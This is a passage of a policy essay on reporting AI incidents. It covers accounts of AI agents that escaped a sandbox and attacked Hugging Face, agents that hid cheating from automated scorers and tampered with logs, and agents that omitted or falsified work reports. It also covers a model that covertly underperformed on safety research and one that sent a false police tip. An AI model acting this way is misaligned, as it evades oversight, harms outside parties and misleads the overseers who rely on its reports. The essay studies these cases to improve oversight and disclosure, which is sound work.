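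| July 20 | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 9 after | July 23 | August 4 |

If the reporting period began on July 20, OpenAI comfortably met both deadlines by disclosing the incident publicly the next day. A regulator that checked only whether the disclosure was on time would have found no fault, even though OpenAI had failed to notice the incident for nine days.

A short reporting deadline helps most when the law also counts warning signs as incidents, because the clock then starts at the earlier warnings. If the clock had started on June 27, a 72-hour report would have been due eleven days before the break-in, and a 15-day report in the middle of it. If it had started on July 5, the 15-day report would have been due a week after the intrusion ended.

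An early report would not have stopped the agents by itself, because OpenAI already had the facts and had kept the test running. But somebody would have had to write it, and a senior person would probably have read it before it went to the government. OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the message board that way.

### Whether the law required a report

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. A deputy director told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The hack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, so only the law's clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied.

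Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that clause in July and found every part of it uncertain. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the clause's exception for tests designed to elicit deception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena interpret the exception more narrowly, which fits the text better because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

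They thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest part of the definition to meet, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would have raised the same doubts had they been in force.

Evidence that OpenAI published after the hearing makes the question harder to decide. On August 26, sixteen days after the state gave its answer, OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to trick the automated evaluator. It also called the incident the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, and warned that attackers might copy the method. A lawyer could use the tampering to argue that the agents had deceived their developer, and the warning to argue that catastrophic risk had increased.

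Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to help officials judge whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but under the clause a company has to judge both before it owes a report. Even when a report is due, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI volunteered far more, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement.

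OpenAI still released its voluntary account in stages. Its statement of July 21 described the escape and the break-in. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. It did not make the warnings of May and June public until August. Reporting a complicated incident in stages is reasonable, provided that someone can insist on the later reports.

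OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover the June 27 alert, because the activity staff had found was inside OpenAI's own network. The federal definition of a control incident includes events that affect nobody outside the developer, so it would be more likely to cover that alert.

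### What the agents told one another

The agents had more information about the attack than anyone at OpenAI did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why none of that information reached a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

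About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which then alerted a human.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, so ignorance does not explain why they did not report it. The few that considered reporting gave different reasons for deciding against it. One reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials. Another saw no user it could notify, and METR found that agents that made such remarks did not look for another way to report. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated it as the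 authority.

The agents reported conscientiously to one another on the board, sharing results, warning of dangers and apologising for false alarms. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first obeyed. The agents could evidently describe their own conduct and accept a refusal, but they did both among themselves. OpenAI believes they learned to improvise channels like the board partly because it had trained its models to collaborate through an official channel.

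Many agents also had an innocent problem to report at the outset, a broken test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agent that set up the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking other agents for ideas. If it had told staff instead, OpenAI could have removed the task.

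At least one agent identified another agent's work as malicious and refused to take part. A different agent kept using stolen access but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Such restraint was rare, and the refusal did not help overseers because the agent that refused told no human what it had seen.

### Who the agents were trying to fool

METR found that the agents put great effort into concealment, but nearly all of it was aimed at software. They wrongly believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and that reasoning was weak. The clearest cases of it targeted Hugging Face and included a malicious code change with a harmless-looking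 description.

This counts against the idea that the agents were conspiring against their human overseers. But a transcript altered to fool a scorer can also mislead a human investigator. METR found false output in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of it from small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded false output, but then an investigator could not assume that everything in those logs was true.

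### What the investigators could not check

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgments about drafting and redactions. It says it stands by its findings.

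The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that the agents made errors and sometimes described misconduct too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

The count of three to six agents is therefore somewhat uncertain. But even if the search missed nine in ten cases, at most about 60 of the 1,300 agents, or under 5 percent, would have considered telling a human. The search probably didn't miss an alert that reached a person, because OpenAI's staff would have known about it. METR studied only agents that had used the message board, not the tens of thousands of others that OpenAI launched around the same time.

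Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, called it "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when". The dates from May 26 to July 5 come largely from OpenAI, so most of the evidence on how it handled its warnings is self-reported. The dates make the company look bad, which is some reason to believe them, but they don't show whether it left out other warnings.

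### More than 80 losses of control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used legal powers to get more information from OpenAI. His office subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on November 16. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most.

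IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state. It is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. The complaint alleges that in June OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. It also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a library of shared code. Separately, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. No court has ruled on the allegations.

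On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting incidents but was still slow to act on them. Two hours is also much longer than the 30 minutes its new rule gives staff to rule out a false alarm.

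The lawsuit could affect how willing companies are to report. NPR notes that the suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But the state also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. A competitor might decide to disclose less, or to disclose more fully, probably depending on whether the court gives OpenAI any credit for what it volunteered.

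### What Anthropic found when it looked

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs, so staff who read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all three. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, California's law also did not apply to these incidents or to a similar one at Meta.

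In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. That was a fair question, since Anthropic's first scan had missed one of four incidents, according to *Deviant Machines*.

In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task and had reasoned in a biased way, tending to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. This bias is an obstacle to self-reporting, because an agent that has persuaded itself that its surroundings are simulated has no reason to think there is anything to report. The obstacle at OpenAI was different, since agents there recognised that they were attacking a real company and told no one.

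Anthropic also gave METR broader access than OpenAI had. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR may therefore be able to investigate what Anthropic knew before the incidents, which it could not do at OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, including the unauthorised use of government systems that prompted the White House's statement on reporting. Another was a false tip to the police, dated July 18, which the company did not find until about ten weeks later, in late September. OpenAI's detection lag was nine days. Anthropic announced the results of its July review twelve days after the tip, but that review covered cybersecurity tests and, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) explains, looked specifically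 for models that had reached the internet from inside those tests.

Police may act on a tip the day it arrives, so a correction is most useful in the first few hours. Under a 72-hour deadline that started when Anthropic discovered the tip, the correction would have come more than two months late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company expanding its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Because offline monitoring examines what an agent has already done, it could have led to an earlier correction, but it could not have stopped the tip from reaching the police.

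## Whether agents tell their overseers the truth

None of the agents that METR studied after the attack on Hugging Face alerted a human, but this is weak evidence of how honest an agent would be if reporting were part of its job. Reports from coding agents are better evidence, since these agents normally finish a task by writing an account of what they did. The programmer who set the task often relies on that account instead of following every step, and so is in much the same position as an overseer.

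Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents gave in real programming sessions against the records of their work. In 162 of the reports, or 37 percent, they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

### Ignorance, omission and falsehood

An agent's report can mislead because the agent doesn't know what happened, leaves out something it knows, or states something false. An overseer may learn what the agent left out by asking directly, but only if the agent knows it.

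Yang and colleagues give an example of ignorance. A programmer reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and, without checking that it worked, wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The programmer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged, and found that the code was discarding every database command.

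*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates honesty from accuracy. An agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgment or say something true that conflicts with its own judgment. If the shop's agent believed its refunds had failed but told the owner they had gone through, it would be dishonest even if the customers had received their money.

Agents can also misjudge whether they have broken a rule. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes giving models hacking exercises with a fixed scope and then asking them whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. All five models cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and they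 described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. An overseer would probably learn more by asking which systems an agent had connected to than whether it had broken the rules.

Agents can omit facts or make false statements during ordinary work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two agents at OpenAI that weakened the company's safety monitoring. One left this out of its report, and the other falsely denied it when a user asked directly.

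### Reports that nobody pressed the agent to falsify

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined agents that had no obvious reason to lie, such as a secret to protect. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to take in all of them at once. They also instructed each agent to say how it had scoped its review.

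The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, even by this generous standard. Another AI model then judged whether the agent's final report disclosed the gap. The table shows what agents did when their review was incomplete.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed a full review |
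|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

A rule against false statements would catch most of Opus 5's misleading reports but few of Grok-4.6's, which mostly misled by omission. Someone relying on either agent's reports could wrongly think the review was complete. A reporting duty would have to require the agent to list what it had not done, so that leaving something off the list would be a false statement.

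Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files that some agents did not read. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

Agents seem to be more reliable when they admit falling short than when they report success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the job was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true share of mistaken admissions could still be as high as about 13 percent. But Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. Of those claims, 69 percent overstated success.

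Newer models are not necessarily more candid. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its Astra 6.1 model, partly because of how the model communicated with users about its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The company did release GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

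### Rewarding a confession separately

Ordinary training may teach a model to leave things out. If a grader gives a lower score to an answer that admits a shortcut, a model that takes one scores higher by not mentioning it.

OpenAI's "confessions" method, which Joglekar and colleagues presented in December 2025, is meant to remove this conflict. The model first answers as usual, then writes a separate confession about how it behaved. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps the reward from cheating and gets a little more for admitting it, which corresponds to a fine of zero for confessing in Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting.

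The main measure is the false negative rate, the share of misbehaviour that the model fails to confess. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's rate as low. That is encouraging, but the rate of false confessions matters just as much, because a model that confessed to everything would have a false negative rate of zero and be useless to an overseer.

The method also depends on the grader that judges during training whether a confession is honest. The grader can reward candour only about things it can verify, so the model might learn to confess only what a grader could have found anyway. Dietz and colleagues warn that training for honesty could in theory make the model's ordinary answers worse, because OpenAI trains the same weights that produce them.

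### Teaching a model to admit a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit serious ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with one correct and one wrong answer. In each training example, a user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 short exchanges, which had nothing to do with secret plans.

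They then gave the model long tasks, some with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it confidential. In one of these, the model organised a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. Other tasks had no hidden objective. Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

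F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0, while the trained model averaged 0.98. The trained model falsely admitted an objective in 0 to 1 percent of ordinary runs. The researchers also divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, this held even when they gave the model an innocent cover story to offer instead.

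In a further experiment, Li and colleagues chose questions so hard that the model consistently got them wrong, and trained it to label its answers according to the facts, not its own beliefs. Most of the improvement in honesty disappeared, but much of it came back when they trained the model to answer according to its mistaken beliefs. The training thus seems to make what a model says match what it believes more closely, which would not help with an error the model hasn't noticed.

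Li and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The hidden objectives came from written instructions, and a model might be less able to describe a goal it acquired in training. The order to keep quiet may also have given the model little reason to hide its objective. In a separate test, the trained model followed its operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent, so it may have confessed partly because it had become less obedient.

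The most serious limitation for an overseer is that the model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. An incident report has to describe what happened, and an overseer who heard only that an agent had orders to leak a location would still have to find out whether it did. The training also did not make the model any less likely to pursue the hidden objective.

### A second persona that reviews the first

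Dietz and colleagues add a small set of weights to the model instead of retraining it. These weights stay off until the model has answered. Once they are on, an "honest persona" reviews the answer with access to the model's internal states.

They tested this on a version of the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk favoured answers that gave countries' populations in parentheses. Because the quirks were invented, an outside reader would have no reason to recognise exploiting them as misconduct.

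The best version of the persona flagged 96.6 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of the clean ones. Without the persona, the model produced no admissions. An ordinary Llama model given no information about the quirks still flagged 46.1 percent of the bad answers, so visible clues may explain part of the persona's success. The remaining difference suggests that the persona had access to information that a reader could not get from the text.

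The persona cannot make the working model's answers worse, so a developer could make it as suspicious as they liked. But only someone with access to the weights can install it, so an overseer must rely on the developer to run it honestly. Dietz and colleagues also tested two to four wordings of the persona's instruction for each version and reported the best, so it might perform worse with an untried wording.

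### One run in a thousand

Half of the answers in the persona's test were bad. Misconduct should be much rarer in ordinary use, so a confession there would be a much less reliable sign that the agent had done something wrong.

Suppose an agent completes a million runs and misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000. It admits 90 percent of its misconduct, and it wrongly confesses in 1 percent of clean runs.

- In the 1,000 runs with misconduct, it confesses 900 times and hides 100 cases.
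- In the 999,000 clean runs, it wrongly confesses 9,990 times and gives a correct report 989,010 times.

About 99 percent of all the reports are true, but only 900 of the 10,890 confessions are, or 8.3 percent. In general, if *b* is the share of runs with misconduct, *h* the share of misconduct the agent admits and *f* the share of clean runs in which it wrongly confesses, then

share of confessions that are true = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

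An overseer who punished an agent or its operator based on a confession alone would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. But the confessions are valuable as leads. An overseer would have to examine about 1,000 randomly chosen runs to find one case of misconduct, but only about 12 runs in which the agent had confessed. At ten minutes each, checking every confession would take 1,815 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

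The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the fourth row, which uses both rates that Dietz and colleagues measured.

| Change to the example | Confessions to check | Share that are true | Cases still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,890 | 8.3% | 100 |
| False confessions fall to 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 100 |
| Misconduct rises to 1 run in 400 | 12,225 | 18% | 250 |
| The honest persona's rates, 96.6% and 4.7% | 47,919 | 2.0% | 34 |
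| The agent admits only 10% of its misconduct | 10,090 | 1.0% | 900 |

The honest persona would uncover 66 more cases than the agent in the example, but it would produce more than four times as many confessions to check. When misconduct is rare, reducing false confessions affects an overseer's workload far more than raising the rate of true ones.

The rate of 1 in 400 is OpenAI's own estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about that share of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Tests that tempt a model to cheat give much higher figures. In one set of 25 scenarios, rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher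 Scores*. An overseer would therefore need an estimate for the particular model and kind of work before deciding how much to trust a confession.

### When silence pays

The last row of the table is the most worrying because an overseer could easily mistake it for the first. Confessions fall by only 7 percent, since most were already false, while hidden cases rise ninefold.

An agent might admit 90 percent of its misconduct in tests but much less in use. In a test of confessions, admitting misconduct has no bad consequences for the model. If an operator later used confessions to decide which agents to shut down or retrain, agents would benefit from staying silent. Further training on the operator's ratings could then teach them to do so, even if nobody intended it. Cohen and colleagues' argument about deception implies that a capable long-term planner might choose silence even without further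 training.

Models seem to be more honest when they have less reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressured models to contradict their beliefs, then removed the pressure and asked whether they had lied. Their answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This supports the idea behind confessions, but an agent running a shop would still be under pressure to make a profit when it had to report.

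A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI reported on training that reduced "covert actions", its term for deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate for its o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the models' awareness of being tested may explain part of the drop. The problem persists, since OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

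Even an accurate average can be misleading. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 bad runs in the example involve minor shortcuts, and the agent admits 893 of them. The other 50 involve serious misconduct, and it admits 7. The agent has admitted 90 percent of the bad runs, but it has hidden 43 of the 50 that an overseer most needs to know about. Testers would have to measure the admission rate for serious misconduct separately, and they have few real cases to measure it on.

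### Work that fell short without a word

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed that it was abandoning workable solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. A single report would be unlikely to reveal this kind of omission.

OpenAI published its investigation, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, on November 4. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like work to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. The earlier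 GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

Open refusals explain little of this six-percentage-point gap. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded those refusals, and 4.7 after it also excluded runs in which Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it had decided to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. So in most of the affected runs, Astra had not written down a decision to withhold help that it could later have confessed.

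In a plainer case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left out the reasoning and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. In employees' everyday use, Astra's chain of thought showed it deciding to withhold help without saying so in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the figure for safety requests might be a lower bound.

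The motive is disputed. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, since telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and it found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with work such as training other models to evade safeguards. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Nanda seems right whatever the motive, because a researcher misled about an obstacle may abandon a method that works.

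OpenAI also found a possible cause in the training, which may have rewarded covert withholding. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one automated grader rated covert withholding more favourably than either an open refusal or full effort. The company has not shown that this grader was responsible.

### What agents have managed to hide

Agents inside AI companies had concealed misconduct before the July attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that ignored an instruction to use certain software and then added code to erase the evidence of how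 it had reached its answer. It also describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole although its instructions had ruled out cheating and workarounds.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but it expected that within months such deployments would become harder to stop.

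The published findings may understate the problem. Any company could withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it, or redact its own non-public information. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. For now, an investigator who has a reason to look can often find out what a dishonest agent did. Knowing when to look is harder, because a false report that all went well gives the investigator no reason to check.

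### Agents that report their users

An agent may also report too much, to people who never asked it to. In a 2025 test, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional pharmaceutical company, where it found evidence of manipulated clinical trial data. Its instructions were vague and did not tell it to contact anyone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom, with detailed documentation.

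A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly said that researchers had reproduced this kind of behaviour in other models but that apparently nobody had seen it outside research. A case outside research has since become public, the false tip to the police that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

The commentary predicts that once lawmakers know an AI system can inform the police, they will insist that it do so. It expects this to harm mostly innocent people, such as researchers testing a model's safeguards or people who are just curious, because many questions about dangerous subjects have harmless motives. If 1 user in 1,000 was planning a crime and an agent judged its users with the error rates in the example above, 11 of every 12 people it reported would be innocent. A malicious person could cause more innocent people to be reported by hiding instructions in a document telling an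 agent to report the document's reader.

The prospect of such a duty could also make companies less open. The commentary gives an example from its author's 1977 internship at Bell Labs, where a colleague worked out how to count the money that pay phones had kept for calls that never went through. A manager told the group never to mention it, because state regulators might have made phone companies refit their pay phones at enormous cost. An AI company that feared a duty to inform on customers might be reluctant to publish tests like Anthropic's.

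### Whom an agent should answer to

If the owner of the online shop tells the agent to ignore every refund request, the agent could tell the owner that it refuses, alert its model's developer, or write to a consumer-protection office.

The owner has the strongest claim to be told about the agent's own mistakes, as a human agent's principal does, and can usually correct them fastest. But a duty to report only to the owner would be useless in this case, because the owner is the one breaking the rules.

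The developer could notice the same problem in thousands of shops and retrain the model. But it also has reasons to keep an embarrassing discovery quiet, and many business customers would object if their software reported on them to the developer.

A duty to report to the state would avoid both conflicts of interest. It also follows naturally from O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following agents, at least where a statute requires a report. The drawbacks are false accusations and the loss of privacy. According to the O'Reilly commentary, the loss of privacy is especially serious in the United States because the country has no general privacy law like Europe's. An agent working for a shop that sells in twenty countries would also need to know which government to tell.

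These duties need not be equally strong. An agent could be required to report its own conduct fully to its operator and to say openly when it refuses to do something, as Nanda suggests. If it suspected the operator of wrongdoing, it could alert a person outside the operator's control, who would examine the evidence before anyone contacted the authorities. The law could make an exception for immediate danger to life, where waiting for a review might do more harm than a false alarm. The reviewer would catch some errors like the false police tip before they did harm, but at the error rates in the example would also have to dismiss about eleven reports for each one worth passing on.

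## Checking reports against independent evidence

Yang and colleagues could tell that 37 percent of coding agents' reports contained an unsupported claim only because they had records of what the agents had done. An overseer also needs records to verify reports, and at least some should come from people or systems that the reporter does not control. Each source has gaps. For instance, an activity log can show what an agent did but often not why, and an employee may know that a company ignored a warning without having seen the log.

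### What an activity log has to contain

Suppose the online shop's agent pays a supplier twice. A log that lists both payments proves the mistake but doesn't show its cause. The owner's instructions may have been unclear, or the payment site may have returned a false error after the first payment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

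To tell these causes apart, investigators need a record of every input and output. It should include the developer's and user's instructions, the web pages the agent read, its reasoning and its actions, all with times and identifiers. It should also cover the scaffolding, the software that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. If the scaffolding dropped an error message, a log of the model alone would make the model appear to be at fault. Ezell and colleagues also want to know how the agent gained access to each tool and what state the tool was in before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. To rerun the events, investigators also need the exact version of the model and a list of recent changes to the system.

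Public accounts of incidents rarely explain why an agent acted as it did. In 2025 researchers found that an attacker could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by emailing it hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices do not explain why the agent complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, and these two failures need different remedies.

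A job shared by several agents needs a fuller record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, recommends logging every handoff between agents and giving each running copy its own identifier. It also suggests recording what each agent inferred from a message, because a false belief can start with that inference.

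AI agents can mistake one another's output for independent evidence, as happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A Claude model asked to look it up created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A log of who had created each file, and from what, would have exposed the mistake, but a log of only which files existed would have supported it, because the empty file would have appeared there.

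Better records help when part of a chain of events is missing or the decisive step is hard to find, but investigators cannot use them to identify a culprit when harm arises from many actions that were each reasonable. In such cases, Reid and colleagues say, the outcome can be attributed only to the agents as a group.

Records also tend to cover only what happens within one company. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the company to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. Still, if the shop's signed record shows an order for $450 and the wholesaler's shows $540, an overseer knows that at least one of them is wrong.

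### Who can change the log, and how long it lasts

An agent's log should sit on a separate system that accepts new entries but does not let the agent change old ones. Otherwise, the agent could alter the evidence against it. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights by July 19 over computers that ran the service hosting their message board. OpenAI copied the board for investigators on July 20. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no case in which they succeeded. It considers a significant alteration unlikely but could not rule one out. If a system beyond the agents' reach had copied the board continuously, investigators could have compared that copy with the board to check for changes.

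Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. They also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate the times. A regulator would need them to enforce a 72-hour deadline.

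Companies often delete logs quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Thirty days is too short when incidents are discovered late. Anthropic took about ten weeks to find its agent's false police tip, and a 30-day limit would have deleted the log of such an event almost six weeks before anyone looked for it. The two-year period would not have helped, because it applies only to violations already detected.

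The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act sets the same minimum for operators. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement of the high-risk rules became law in July, so neither duty applies yet. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and a business that uses an agent through someone else's website may control none.

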